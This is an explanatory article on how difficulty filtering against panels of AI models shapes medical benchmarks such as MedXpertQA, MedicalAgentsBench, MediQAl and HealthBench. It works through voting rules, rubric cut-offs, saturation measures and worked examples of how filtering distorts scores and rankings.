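# Difficulty filtering of medical AI benchmarks against frontier models, and how it changes what they measure

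## What difficulty filtering is and why benchmark builders use it

A medical AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or patient cases used to measure and compare how well artificial intelligence models, mostly large language models, handle medical work. Some benchmark builders use difficulty filtering, which means they test candidate questions on a group of existing models, the filter panel, and discard those the panel already handles well. The cutoff, called the retention threshold, divides the questions into a retained set, which becomes the benchmark, and a discarded set, which readers usually don't see. Filtering can lower scores sharply. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly answered 88.2% of a set of US licensing-exam questions, but 32.2% of the hundred questions kept from that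 set.

### Items, answer keys and rubrics

An item is one question, case or conversation together with whatever a grader needs to mark it. Builders begin with a pool of candidate items that is often far larger than the finished benchmark. Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) gathered 37,543 questions from licensing exams, specialty board exams and textbooks for *MedXpertQA*, their benchmark of specialist-level questions, and published 4,460. Other builders ask clinicians to write cases from their own practice, which is slower. Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) present five such cases in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*.

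The answer key for a multiple-choice question is a single letter, so marking requires no medical training. The score is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) scores accuracy strictly, counting a refusal or an unreadable output as a wrong answer.

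A free-text answer can't be scored by matching a letter, as a multiple-choice answer can, so physicians write a rubric for it. A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached, positive for things a good answer should contain and, in many rubrics, negative for errors and dangerous advice. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases, has 30 criteria for every case, while Ismail and colleagues derived between 25 and 62 per case from an ideal answer that a clinician had drafted. A grader, now usually another language model, then decides whether the response meets each criterion.

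The rubric score is the share of the weighted points that a response earns. The best-known version comes from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI developed with 262 physicians. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula. The grader adds up the points for all criteria the response meets, including penalties, and divides by the total positive points available. The model's overall score is the mean over all cases, limited to the range 0 to 1.

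The documentation of Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source version of the test, works through a case in which a woman with type 2 diabetes is about to start insulin and is afraid of needles. Here are four of its criteria, with two invented responses:

| Criterion | Points | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why insulin is indicated | +5 | met | met |
| Gives safety monitoring instructions | +7 | met | met |
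| Addresses the fear of needles | +6 | not met | met |
| Fabricates clinical information | −8 | not met | met |
| Rubric score | 18 available | 12/18 = 0.67 | 10/18 = 0.56 |

Response B covers everything but still scores lower because it made something up. A response that only explained the indication and also fabricated a finding would score −3 out of 18 points, so the score for a single case can fall below zero. Other rubrics have no penalties. Ismail and colleagues weight each criterion from 1 to 5 and divide the total weight of the criteria met by the total weight of all criteria, so a 0.5 on their rubric and a 0.5 on HealthBench are different quantities. Rubric scores are also noisier than accuracy. Two physicians who independently marked the same responses for Hisada and colleagues agreed on 75.6% of the criteria.

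### Saturation

A benchmark stops being useful for comparison once the best models all score about the same, near the top of the scale. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the leading scores are too close together to separate statistically and are near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. They call it stagnation when only the first condition holds. Human-level performance is not part of the definition, since two models can both outscore physicians and still differ from each other. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined, 29 showed high or very high saturation.

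The most useful recent evidence for medicine comes from *From Small to Large*, published in November 2026. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested fourteen models from six providers on 3,076 questions from four public benchmarks, using the same prompt for every model. The questions included 1,273 from MedQA-USMLE, which draws on the US licensing exam, and 1,000 from MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams. Another 500 came from PubMedQA, which asks for a yes, no or maybe about a research abstract, and 303 from MedBullets, a bank of practice cases for the later licensing exams. The study's analysis of question difficulty uses twelve of the models, a smaller and a larger one from each provider.

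Two models reached the best score on MedQA-USMLE, 94.7%, and the top four were within one percentage point of each other. A leading result on the same exam in 2022 was 60.2%. Freyer and colleagues have since measured 96.86% on the same 1,273 questions with GPT-6.1 Sol, so the headroom, the gap between the best current score and the highest attainable one, is about three points at most. On MedMCQA, the best model scored 83.8%, compared with 90% for human experts. On PubMedQA, the best score was 81.6%, barely above the 81.2% GPT-4 scored in 2023, which seems closer to stagnation than saturation. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that, of the four benchmarks, only MedQA-USMLE has saturated.

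Akhtar and colleagues also offer an index, and it is worth trying on these numbers because it shows how slippery the notion is. They divide the gap between the first and the fifth model by the standard error of that gap, call the result R, and compute exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the top five bunch together. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they put the square root of the number of questions into the standard error in place of the number itself. The scores of Nananukul and Kejriwal then give about 0.81 for MedQA-USMLE and 0.91 for MedMCQA. So the exam with sixteen points still to gain comes out as the more saturated of the two. The index registers crowding at the top, and crowding happens on unsolved exams as well. (With the full question count the MedQA-USMLE figure drops to almost nothing, since the fifth model, at 92.0%, then counts as clearly behind.)

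A simpler measure is the number of questions that every model answers correctly. All twelve models correctly answered 1,448 of the 3,076 questions, or 47.1%. One of the twelve was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from July 2024 that scored only 67.5% on the licensing exam. The share was 57% on PubMedQA, 52% on MedQA-USMLE, 40% on MedMCQA and 33% on MedBullets. PubMedQA has the highest share of these questions but also the lowest top score, so even the best model can be far from a benchmark's ceiling when every model answers half the questions correctly.

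### What an item adds to a ranking

A ranking depends on differences between scores. An item that two models both answer correctly, or both answer incorrectly, doesn't change the difference between their scores. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of questions on Indian financial regulation, counts how many pairs of models an item separates. When k of twelve models answer an item correctly, it separates k(12 − k) of the 66 possible pairs. That is 36 pairs when half the models succeed, 11 when one or eleven succeed, and none when all succeed or all fail. In that benchmark, 148 of 406 items separated no pair.

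On all 3,076 medical questions, Qwen 3.7 Plus, the best model overall, answered 2,717 correctly (88.3%) and Llama 3.1 8B answered 2,006 (65.2%). Without the 1,448 easy questions, they have 1,269 (77.9%) and 558 (34.3%) correct out of 1,628. The gap grows from 23 to 44 percentage points, and the headroom nearly doubles. But the order of the twelve models stays the same, and the two models still differ by 711 questions. A paired significance test would also give the same result as before, because it uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The 107 questions that every model missed could also be removed without changing the order.

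A thirteenth model might break the unanimity among these twelve. Even items that don't help rank the models affect their absolute scores. All twelve models, including one with only 4 billion parameters, can answer nearly half of these questions, which is a finding about medical AI that the score no longer reflects once those items are removed.

### The reasons for filtering

Builders most often say they filter for headroom, the room left for scores to rise. Zuo and colleagues note that an OpenAI model had already reached 96% on MedQA-USMLE. Shao and colleagues, who wanted to compare single models with groups of models that discuss a case, argue that easy exam questions hide the difference because plain models also do well on them. Outside medicine, *APEX-Accounting* (2026) reports that frontier models scored consistently high on a pool of 599 candidate tasks, which made them hard to tell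 apart, so the benchmark includes only the hardest groups of tasks.

Some builders want harder questions to test a different kind of reasoning as well as to widen the range of scores. Ismail and colleagues argue that the dangerous failures occur in cases where the evidence conflicts and the right action may be to withhold a treatment, and that ordinary exam questions never test such cases. In their five cases, the models met 80 to 90% of the trivial criteria and 32 to 42% of the critical ones. Shao and colleagues had medical students rate the reasoning each question required on a five-level scale, and the filtered questions tended to rate higher. This is some support for the idea that questions that are hard for models require deeper reasoning, though the sample was ten questions from each side of the filter per dataset.

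Cost is another reason to filter, but how much it matters depends heavily on the format. It is a weak reason for multiple-choice questions that need only one model call each. Nananukul and Kejriwal ran twelve models on all 3,076 questions for a total of $60.60. Cost is a stronger reason for systems in which several models work together on each case. Shao and colleagues judged these systems too expensive to run on the full datasets, which contain about 10,200 questions in total, so they cut the datasets to 862 questions. *DeonticBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over legal and policy rules, justifies its small hard set in much the same way.

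The argument for difficulty filtering is strongest where people do the grading. In *ClinEdge* (2026), a set of difficult patient cases, experts graded 224 evaluations. They read the reasoning even behind multiple-choice answers and failed those that reached the right option through faulty reasoning. When grading is this thorough, each easy case takes up expert time without helping to distinguish between models. However, a filter on rubric scores can only run once the rubrics exist, so the hours spent on rubrics for discarded cases are lost. Hisada and colleagues needed about 80 physician-hours and 860,000 yen for 80 cases, even though they adapted existing rubrics. The savings come later, each time experts grade another model.

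Another reason to filter is to get more information from each item. Item response theory, a branch of educational testing, places the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers on one scale. An item gives the most information about a model when the two are close, which is roughly when the model has an even chance of getting it right. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) illustrates this for language models. This supports dropping both very easy and very hard items, but most difficulty filters drop only the easy ones. By the count of pairs above, an item that nine of twelve models solve separates as many pairs as one that three solve (27 each), yet a rule that keeps only items fewer than half the panel can answer discards the first and keeps the second. The best argument for dropping only easy items is that, if models keep improving, the item that three models solve today will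 be the one that separates their successors.

### Model results, human difficulty and quality review

Builders also discard items for other reasons, and the published counts do not always separate these reasons, though *MedXpertQA* does. It started with 37,543 questions and used records of how thousands of people had answered them to remove those that people found easy, which left 10,146. Filtering by the votes of eight AI models reduced these to 4,737. A check for near-duplicates removed 54 more. Licensed physicians then reviewed the questions for errors and missing information, corrected most of the faulty ones and removed 223. The human-difficulty step accounted for most of the removals, but the models' votes then removed more than half of the remaining questions, so difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for models.

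Quality review, unlike either kind of difficulty filtering, checks whether an item is sound. Reviewers removed 21 of the questions that Shao and colleagues had selected, five because they had wrong answers, five because they gave too little clinical context and eleven because they were clinically irrelevant. Model results cannot show whether an item is sound. *ARCH-B* (2026), a non-medical benchmark that screened 2,200 questions with four models, treats an item that all four miss as possibly hard, ambiguous or invalid, and sends it to a human reader.

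A fixed rule, such as a minimum length or a cutoff on how many people answered correctly, keeps the same items whichever models exist at the time, but when model outputs decide, the items kept depend on which models were on the panel. This is another difference between the two approaches, and it is central to *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026).

To interpret a score of 32% on a filtered medical benchmark, readers need to know how many models were used to filter the items and how much of the low score the retention threshold fixed in advance. They also need to know whether the models used for filtering score lower than equally good models that were not, and how many of the items that strong models fail have a wrong answer key or a grading criterion that physicians would dispute. Another consideration is which kinds of clinical work the discarded items covered,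 and whether models had memorised those items or could simply answer them. If next year's model scores 60%, the 28-point gain may reflect improvement at medicine in general or only on items that an older set of models happened to get wrong.

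## Filtering multiple-choice questions by the votes of models

In a multiple-choice filter, every model on a panel answers each candidate question, and each correct answer counts as a vote to discard it. The benchmark's builder chooses which models vote, how many attempts each one gets, and how many correct answers remove a question. Four medical benchmarks from 2025 differ widely in these choices.

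### How MedXpertQA chose its questions

The steps that cut MedXpertQA's pool from 37,543 questions to 4,460 affected text and image questions differently. Zuo and colleagues collected 26,675 text questions and 10,868 image questions. Filtering by human results removed 81% of the text questions but only 53% of the image questions. Filtering by model votes then removed 48% of the remaining text questions and 59% of the remaining image questions.

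The human filter uses records of which option each person chose. Most of these people were senior medical students or trainees preparing for licensing exams. Zuo and colleagues treat the crowd's choices as a prediction and calculate its Brier score, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from the truth. For a question with N options, B = (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)², where pᵢ is the share of people who chose option i, and yᵢ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A score of zero means everyone chose correctly.

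Unlike accuracy, the Brier score depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose 70% of people answer a four-option question correctly. If the other 30% spread evenly over the three wrong options, B is (0.09 + 3 × 0.01)/4 = 0.03. If they all choose the same wrong option, B is (0.09 + 0.09)/4 = 0.045, so a question with one very tempting wrong option ranks as harder.

Experts had also rated the questions for difficulty. Zuo and colleagues sorted these ratings into three levels and set a separate Brier score cutoff for each, between the 3rd and the 25th percentile of all scores. The step removed 73% of the pool, but cutoffs counted from the easy end would have removed at most a quarter, so the percentiles presumably count from the hard end. About 17% of the questions lacked the necessary annotations and did not go through this filter.

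The filter used eight models, and five of them voted on each question. Three small models voted on the text questions (Qwen2.5-7B, InternLM2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B) and three others on the image questions (Qwen2-VL-7B, InternVL2-8B and Llama 3.2 11B Vision). Two much stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, voted on both. Each small model attempted a question four times. Zuo and colleagues count 14 votes per question, which implies that each strong model attempted it once.

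A question is removed if any model answers it correctly on every attempt, and kept if all the models get it wrong. A question that a small model gets right on three of four attempts can meet neither condition. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt each question only once, so a correct answer from either removes it. Taken literally, the rule keeps only questions that both of these strong models missed.

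The description of the method puts the models' votes before the human filter, but the table of counts puts them after it. With fixed cutoffs, the order would affect only how many questions each step appears to remove, not the final set. Percentile cutoffs depend on which questions are in the pool, so here the order could have changed which questions survived.

The published questions also differ from the ones the panel saw. After the vote, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reworded the questions and wrote new wrong options, bringing the text questions to ten options each. The panel did not vote on the revised questions. The extra options alone lower scores, since random guessing gets 25% of four-option questions right and 10% of ten-option questions. GPT-4o scores 30.4% on the text part and 84.4% on MedQA-USMLE. Harder sources, two difficulty filters and the extra options together account for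 that gap, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

### Other voting rules

For MedicalAgentsBench, Shao and colleagues ran ten models on eight existing datasets and treated a question as hard if fewer than half of the models answered it correctly. They then took 100 hard questions from each of five datasets and 200 from MedXpertQA. They took only 89 from MedBullets and 73 from the medical subjects of MMLU, a general knowledge test, presumably because no more qualified. The MedXpertQA questions had already passed one model filter, and both filters used the same versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

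This rule limits the ten models' average score to 40% on the answers used for filtering, regardless of what the questions are about, because no retained question has more than four correct answers out of ten. On MedQA, filtering lowered GPT-4o's score from 88.2% to 32.2%, o3-mini's from 93.0% to 52.9%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 63.1% to 13.0%, which is well below the 25% expected from random guessing.

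All ten models scored 74 to 79% on the full PubMedQA set but only 8.8 to 16.2% on its hard part, where guessing among the three answers would earn 33%. Scores can fall below chance because the rule selects questions that most of the panel got wrong, and models tend to repeat the same wrong answer.

The threshold would produce a large drop on almost any pool of questions, so the drop does little to confirm Shao and colleagues' claim that the hard questions demand deeper reasoning. They acknowledge this circularity as a limitation. Their better evidence is the medical students' separate ratings of reasoning depth.

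The French benchmark *MediQAl* (Bazoge, 2025) uses a stricter rule with weaker models. Its questions are ones that students use to prepare for the national exam that decides their residency places. A multiple-choice question was excluded from the test set if any of three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B or Mistral-7B, answered it correctly. Of 17,017 questions with a single correct option, 4,343 remained (26%), as did 3,384 of the 10,617 with several correct options (32%). Bazoge published the removed questions as training and validation data, so anyone can inspect them, which is rare.

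*PrinciplismQA* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests medical ethics with 2,182 multiple-choice and 1,466 open-ended questions. Hong, Wu and colleagues screened the candidate questions with two strong models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and excluded those the models answered correctly. They don't make clear whether one correct answer was enough to exclude a question or both models had to answer correctly, and they don't report how many questions they excluded.

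Rules that sound alike can treat ties differently. Li lists two from outside medicine. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, removed questions that more than four of eight models answered correctly. BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of programming tasks, keeps those that fewer than half of its panel solve. The MMLU-Pro rule would keep a question that exactly half the models get right, while the BigCodeBench-Hard rule would remove it.

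Ties are common on small panels. The four-model screen for *ARCH-B* passed questions that at most half of the panel answered correctly. Of the 2,200 questions, 1,013 passed, including 610 that exactly two models answered correctly. A "fewer than half" rule would have passed 403.

### Ten questions and four models

An invented example makes the rules easier to compare. Model A is the strongest of four models, and a tick marks a correct answer.

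| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 | Q9 | Q10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
| C | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | | | |
| D | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | | | ✓ | |

Three rules for discarding questions give these retained sets and scores:

| Discard a question if | Questions kept | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
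| (no filter) | Q1–Q10 | 80% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| all four models are correct | Q4–Q10 | 71% | 43% | 29% | 29% |
| at least half are correct | Q8–Q10 | 33% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| any model is correct | Q10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The "all correct" rule keeps the models in the same order. Under "at least half correct", A and D tie, although A answered eight of the ten questions and D only five. D's place rests entirely on Q9, which no other model solved and which D may have guessed. The "any correct" rule leaves a single question, which may be very hard or may have the wrong answer marked as correct. (MMLU-Pro's "more than half" would keep Q6 to Q10, five questions where "at least half" keeps three.)

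Real medical questions show the same spread. Nananukul and Kejriwal ran twelve models on 3,076 questions. An "all correct" rule, which removes questions that every model answered correctly, would keep 1,628 of them. An "any correct" rule, which removes questions that at least one model answered correctly, would keep 107. For MedQA-USMLE alone, the figures would be 605 and 12.

Under "any correct", the best model's correct answers account for most of the discarded questions. Qwen 3.7 Plus alone missed only 359 questions, and adding the other eleven models reduces the number kept to 107. Under "all correct", a question is discarded only if every model answers it correctly, so one weak model can keep many easy questions in the benchmark.

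### Panel strength

If model A had not been on the panel, an "any correct" rule applied to B, C and D would have kept Q8 and Q10, and A would have scored 50% on a set where the three panel models scored zero.

MediQAl is close to this situation. Bazoge removed from its single-answer test set every question that any of three small models answered correctly. On the remaining questions, o3 scored 73.2% and GPT-4o 61.0%, while a medical model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.1%, below the 20% expected from guessing. These questions are hard for models about the size of the three used for filtering, but only moderately difficult for the strong models. The test still separates the strong models, which is arguably better than a test that every model fails.

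*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports a more worrying result for a bank of judicial exam questions. A model could answer some of them from the options alone, with the question hidden. The filter removed the questions that a single model could guess this way and kept 67.8% of the bank. With the question hidden, that model then scored 20.4% on the remaining questions, below the 25% expected by chance, but GPT-5.6, which was not used for filtering, scored 51.5%. No version of the filter tested in the study made the questions safe against a better model.

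That filter was meant to find badly written questions rather than hard ones, but the same limit applies to medical benchmarks. A panel's votes show only what those models could do when they voted, and a stronger model may easily answer half of the surviving questions.

### Repeated attempts and lucky guesses

Repeated sampling can make a filter more lenient or more severe, depending on the rule. In MedXpertQA, a small model removes a question only if it answers correctly on all four attempts. A model with an 80% chance of success on each attempt would do this only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and one with a 90% chance about two times in three. If one correct attempt were enough, a model with a 20% chance per attempt would remove the question 59% of the time.

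The four-attempt rule protects hard questions from being removed because of a small model's lucky guesses. A model that picks at random among four options has a 1 in 256 chance of getting all four attempts right. The rule doesn't apply to the strong models on the panel. If GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both guess at random, there is a 44% chance that at least one is right and the question is removed.

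MediQAl's rule is the most vulnerable to lucky guesses. Its questions have five options, so three models guessing independently produce at least one correct answer 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). If the models either knew the answer to a single-answer question or guessed, the 4,343 survivors would imply about 8,480 questions that none of the three knew. The filter would have removed roughly 4,140 of those because of lucky guesses, a third of all the questions it removed. The true figure is probably lower because models often choose the same wrong option, which makes it less likely that at least one guesses correctly.

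Rules that need several correct answers are less likely to remove a question because of lucky guesses. If all ten models guessed on a four-option question, five or more would be right about 8% of the time, so MedicalAgentsBench should lose few questions this way. The chance rises to 21% with PubMedQA's three options. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) dropped reading-comprehension questions that two of three models could answer without seeing the passage. With four options, the chance of that happening by guessing is 15.6%.

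Filtering can also keep questions that a model would normally get right but missed by chance. If MedXpertQA's rule is read literally, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed every retained question when it voted. The same version later scored 21.3% on the text part, about twice the 10% expected from guessing, since the questions by then had ten options. Shao and colleagues tested the version of GPT-4o that had been on the panel and measured about 23% on the same part. Rewording may explain some of these correct answers. The models could probably have answered some of the other questions all along, and a second attempt before publication would have removed some of those.

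### PrinciplismQA and adversarial selection

Hong and colleagues state that their finished dataset "does not reflect adversarial selection", by which they seem to mean that it is not a collection of questions that particular models happened to fail. They cite the spread of difficulty as evidence. Of the 2,182 multiple-choice questions, 558 (25.6%) were answered correctly by every evaluated model, including the small Gemma 3 4B, and only 47 (2.2%) were answered correctly by none.

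These figures are hard to reconcile with the screening that Hong and colleagues describe. In their evaluation, o3 answered 74.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Flash 70.2%. The two shares add up to 144.6%, so at least 44.6% of the questions, or about 973, must have been answered correctly by both models. The screening should have removed those questions, whether it took one correct answer or two to exclude a question.

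The gap may exist because the screening covered only part of the pool, or because the models saw the questions in another form, for instance without the answer options. Expert revision after the screening can't explain a gap this large, since reviewers changed only 393 questions, and neither can chance variation between two runs of the same model.

The claim may well be true, but mainly because the filter seems to have removed much less than its description implies. The spread of scores would be weak evidence for the claim anyway, because a set can be moderately difficult for strong models even after strict selection against weaker ones. On MediQAl's single-answer test set, o3 scores 73.2%, almost the same as its 74.4% here, even though Bazoge used a strict rule to select that set against three named models.

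A better test would be to compare the questions before and after the screening. Li recommends that benchmark builders name the models on the panel and the series they belong to, state the filtering rule and how it handles ties, and keep each model's result on each question. With such records for PrinciplismQA, anyone could count how many questions the filter removed because of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and check whether the 558 questions that every model answered correctly went through it.

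## Setting a threshold on rubric scores, and what it forces on the results

Rubric scores don't mark answers as correct or incorrect, so a builder who wants to keep only hard cases can't count correct answers and has to decide how low a score must be. A case can also have many scores, depending on which model answers, how many times it answers and who grades, so the builder has to choose which to use.

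### Cut-offs, the lowest-scoring N, and weighted sampling

Ismail and colleagues used the simplest rule, a fixed cut-off, and kept a case only if the mean rubric score of three frontier models was below 0.60. *ClinConsensus* similarly excluded cases with a combined score above 50% after physicians graded answers from DeepSeek V3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A cut-off lets the builder fix the difficulty, but the number of cases that remain depends on how the models score. If the three models used by Ismail and colleagues had averaged 0.60 or more on every case, no cases would have remained.

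A builder can instead fix the size and keep the N lowest-scoring items. HealthBench Hard seems to follow this rule. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 1,000 especially difficult examples with low average model scores, and Ismail and colleagues also mention selection by low mean score. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, describes it as examples on which frontier models score below 32%, but that figure is probably a resulting average rather than a cut-off. OpenAI reports that its o3 model scored 59.8% on all of HealthBench and 31.6% on the Hard subset, and a model with that average could still score well above 32% on many individual examples.

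Hua, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a formula to choose the hard items in *LingLanMedBench*, a benchmark of traditional Chinese medicine. They scored 14 models on each item, mostly by accuracy or by overlap with a reference answer, and computed the item's difficulty as D = (1 − μ) + 0.5σ, where μ is the models' mean score and σ measures how much their scores differ. The hard set contains the 400 items with the highest D in each of 13 subtasks. The best overall score among the same 14 models used to select the hard set fell from 51.1 on the full benchmark to 31.9 on the hard set.

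Hua and colleagues call σ the variance, but the letter usually stands for the standard deviation, and the choice changes which items count as hard. If all 14 models miss a single-choice item, D is 1. If one model gets it right, D falls to 0.96 with the variance but rises to 1.06 with the standard deviation. The standard deviation would therefore rank items that one or two models solve above items that none solve, favouring items that still separate models.

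A builder can also sample hard cases at a higher rate than easy ones, which keeps some easy cases in the benchmark. Suppose a pool has 800 easy cases, on which models average 0.80, and 200 hard ones, on which they average 0.30. The pool average is 0.70. Taking 10% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones gives 80 easy and 120 hard cases, with an average of 0.50. If the builder publishes both sampling rates, anyone can recover the pool average of 0.70 by weighting each easy case by 10 and each hard case by 1.67. Reweighting can't recover the pool average if a cut-off has removed all the easy cases.

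HealthBench Professional, a later OpenAI benchmark based on clinicians' conversations, may be a sample of this kind. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) describes its 525 cases as a stratified sample of 15,079 conversations, meaning that cases were drawn separately from several groups. The paper calls the selected cases "high-signal" but gives no sampling rates for easy and hard ones. OpenAI warns that error rates on a non-medical test of disallowed requests, built around cases that its existing models handled badly, are "not representative of average production traffic".

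### Which score the rule uses

A cut-off on the models' mean score can keep a case that one model handles very well. For example, scores of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.35 average 0.57, which would pass Ismail and colleagues' rule. A cut-off on the best model's score would remove that case.

On rubrics with penalties, the mean also depends on how negative scores are treated. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and −0.4 average 0.43, but 0.57 if the negative score counts as zero. A 50% cut-off would keep the case under the first method and drop it under the second. Both methods are in use. *InclusionMed* (2026), which compares several medical benchmarks, averages the raw grades on HealthBench Professional and limits only the final mean to the allowed range. LiveMedBench, another rubric benchmark, limits each case's score, according to *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026).

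The number of answers per model matters too, as it does with multiple-choice votes. *InclusionMed* averages 4,200 grades per model on HealthBench Professional, eight per case. Ismail and colleagues had one answer per model.

More attempts help only if they measure the relevant kind of difficulty. *MedPRMBench* (2026) tests whether models can find errors deliberately inserted into medical reasoning. Its hard subset includes only cases from questions that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered wrongly in all eight attempts. A model with a 50% chance per attempt would fail all eight only 0.4% of the time, so the measurement is precise. The subset consists of the 700 cases that a fixed formula rated least severe among those that met this condition and two others on the type of error. Yet nine frontier models scored on average only 1.5 points lower on the subset than on the full test. The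 difficulty check used a weaker model and a different task (answering the question instead of finding the error), and neither seems to predict what is hard for strong models.

Graders differ in strictness more than in how they rank models. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three models grade the same set of answers, which 20 models had given to 610 mental-health conversations from HealthBench. The three rankings were nearly identical, but Gemini 2.5 Flash graded 0.077 above the common average of 0.524 and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 0.045 below it. Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system scored 0.627 on HealthBench Professional with GPT-5.4 as the grader and 0.659 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a grader is equally lenient on all cases, the lowest-scoring 1,000 stay the same. But with a fixed cut-off of 0.60, a case that averages 0.55 under a strict grader is kept, while the same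 case is removed if a lenient grader gives it 0.67.

For its filter, *ClinConsensus* used physicians' grades to decide which cases scored above 50%, but its main benchmark scores come from GPT-5.1's grades. On the same answers, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, while two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. So 50% in the filter doesn't correspond to 50% in the main benchmark scores.

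The wording of a rubric can also move a case across a cut-off. HealthBench Professional has 1,135 criteria for 525 cases, and some criteria bundle several requirements. Dixit and Hosseini split these bundles into separate criteria, shared the points equally among them, and had the same grader mark the same answers again. If a criterion asks for "at least one" item from a list, an answer that mentions one earns full points before the split but only a share of them afterward. Splitting these criteria lowered scores on the affected conversations by 8.4 points with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the grader and by 15.9 points with GPT-5.4. Splitting criteria that demanded every item on a list raised scores by 18.9 points, since partial answers now earned something. The order of the six models didn't change, but a shift of that size would be enough to decide whether many cases stay in a benchmark.

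### Five cases below 0.60

The July 2026 study by Ismail and colleagues is small enough to rework by hand. Clinicians wrote its five cases using synthetic patient data, and a second clinician reviewed each rubric. GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every case once, without tools or search. A clinician decided which of the 184 criteria each model's answers met. The three models also graded the answers, and where at least two of them disagreed with the clinician, the clinician looked again and made the final decision. The model graders agreed with the clinicians on 93 to 95% of the 552 decisions.

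| Case | Criteria | Gemini | GPT | Claude | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cardiac arrest during brain surgery | 62 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| 2. Digoxin poisoning in a heart-failure patient | 25 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 3. Kidney injury and salicylate poisoning that resemble sepsis | 25 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 4. Ruptured aortic aneurysm, no vascular surgeon on site | 30 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
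| 5. Pre-eclampsia with severe asthma and twins | 42 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Mean of all five | 184 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Mean of cases 1, 4 and 5 | 134 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

All five cases have a three-model mean below 0.60, as the rule requires. If the rule had instead required every model to score below 0.60, it would have excluded cases 2 and 3, where Claude scored 0.64 and 0.65. Claude's lead over GPT would then have shrunk from about 0.09 to 0.02, and Gemini, which is almost level with GPT on the five cases, would have fallen 0.08 behind GPT.

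Keeping the mean but lowering the cut-off to 0.50 would remove the same two cases. A cut-off of 0.40 would leave only cases 1 and 5, and Claude's lead would return to about 0.09. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that five cases can't support conclusions about rankings. In a larger benchmark, removing one case would change the results less, but the choice between filtering on the mean score and on the best model's score would still systematically affect the model that does best on the borderline cases.

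As in MedicalAgentsBench, the rule also limits the result the study could report. The three models' combined mean over the retained cases must be below 0.60, however good the models are. Claude alone could still have averaged more than that if the other two had done badly enough. The actual mean was 0.41, well under the limit, so the rule didn't determine the exact figure. But a reader can't tell how much of the shortfall from full marks reflects the models' limitations and how much reflects discarding the cases they did well on. A rule that keeps the lowest-scoring N cases sets no such limit in advance, although the panel's average on those cases can't be higher than its average on the whole pool.

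### Does the filter make models miss the critical criteria?

The study's main finding is that models met most trivial criteria but only 32 to 42% of the critical ones. Selection by weighted score could produce a gap like this even if the pool had none.

The rubrics contain 108 critical criteria, with a weight of 5, which account for 540 of the 768 points, or 70%. The ten trivial criteria, with a weight of 1, account for ten points. A low score therefore mostly means that an answer failed critical criteria, and the trivial ones barely affect whether a case stays in the benchmark. In a case with this mix of weights, an answer that met every other criterion would score below 0.60 only if it met less than 43% of the critical ones.

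Here is an invented pool of four cases, each with one critical criterion worth 5 points and one trivial criterion worth 1 point:

| Case | Critical criterion | Trivial criterion | Score | Kept below 0.60? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | met | met | 1.00 | no |
| B | met | not met | 0.83 | no |
| C | not met | met | 0.17 | yes |
| D | not met | not met | 0.00 | yes |

The model meets half of the critical criteria and half of the trivial ones in the pool. In the retained set, it still meets half of the trivial criteria but none of the critical ones, and this gap is entirely due to the filter.

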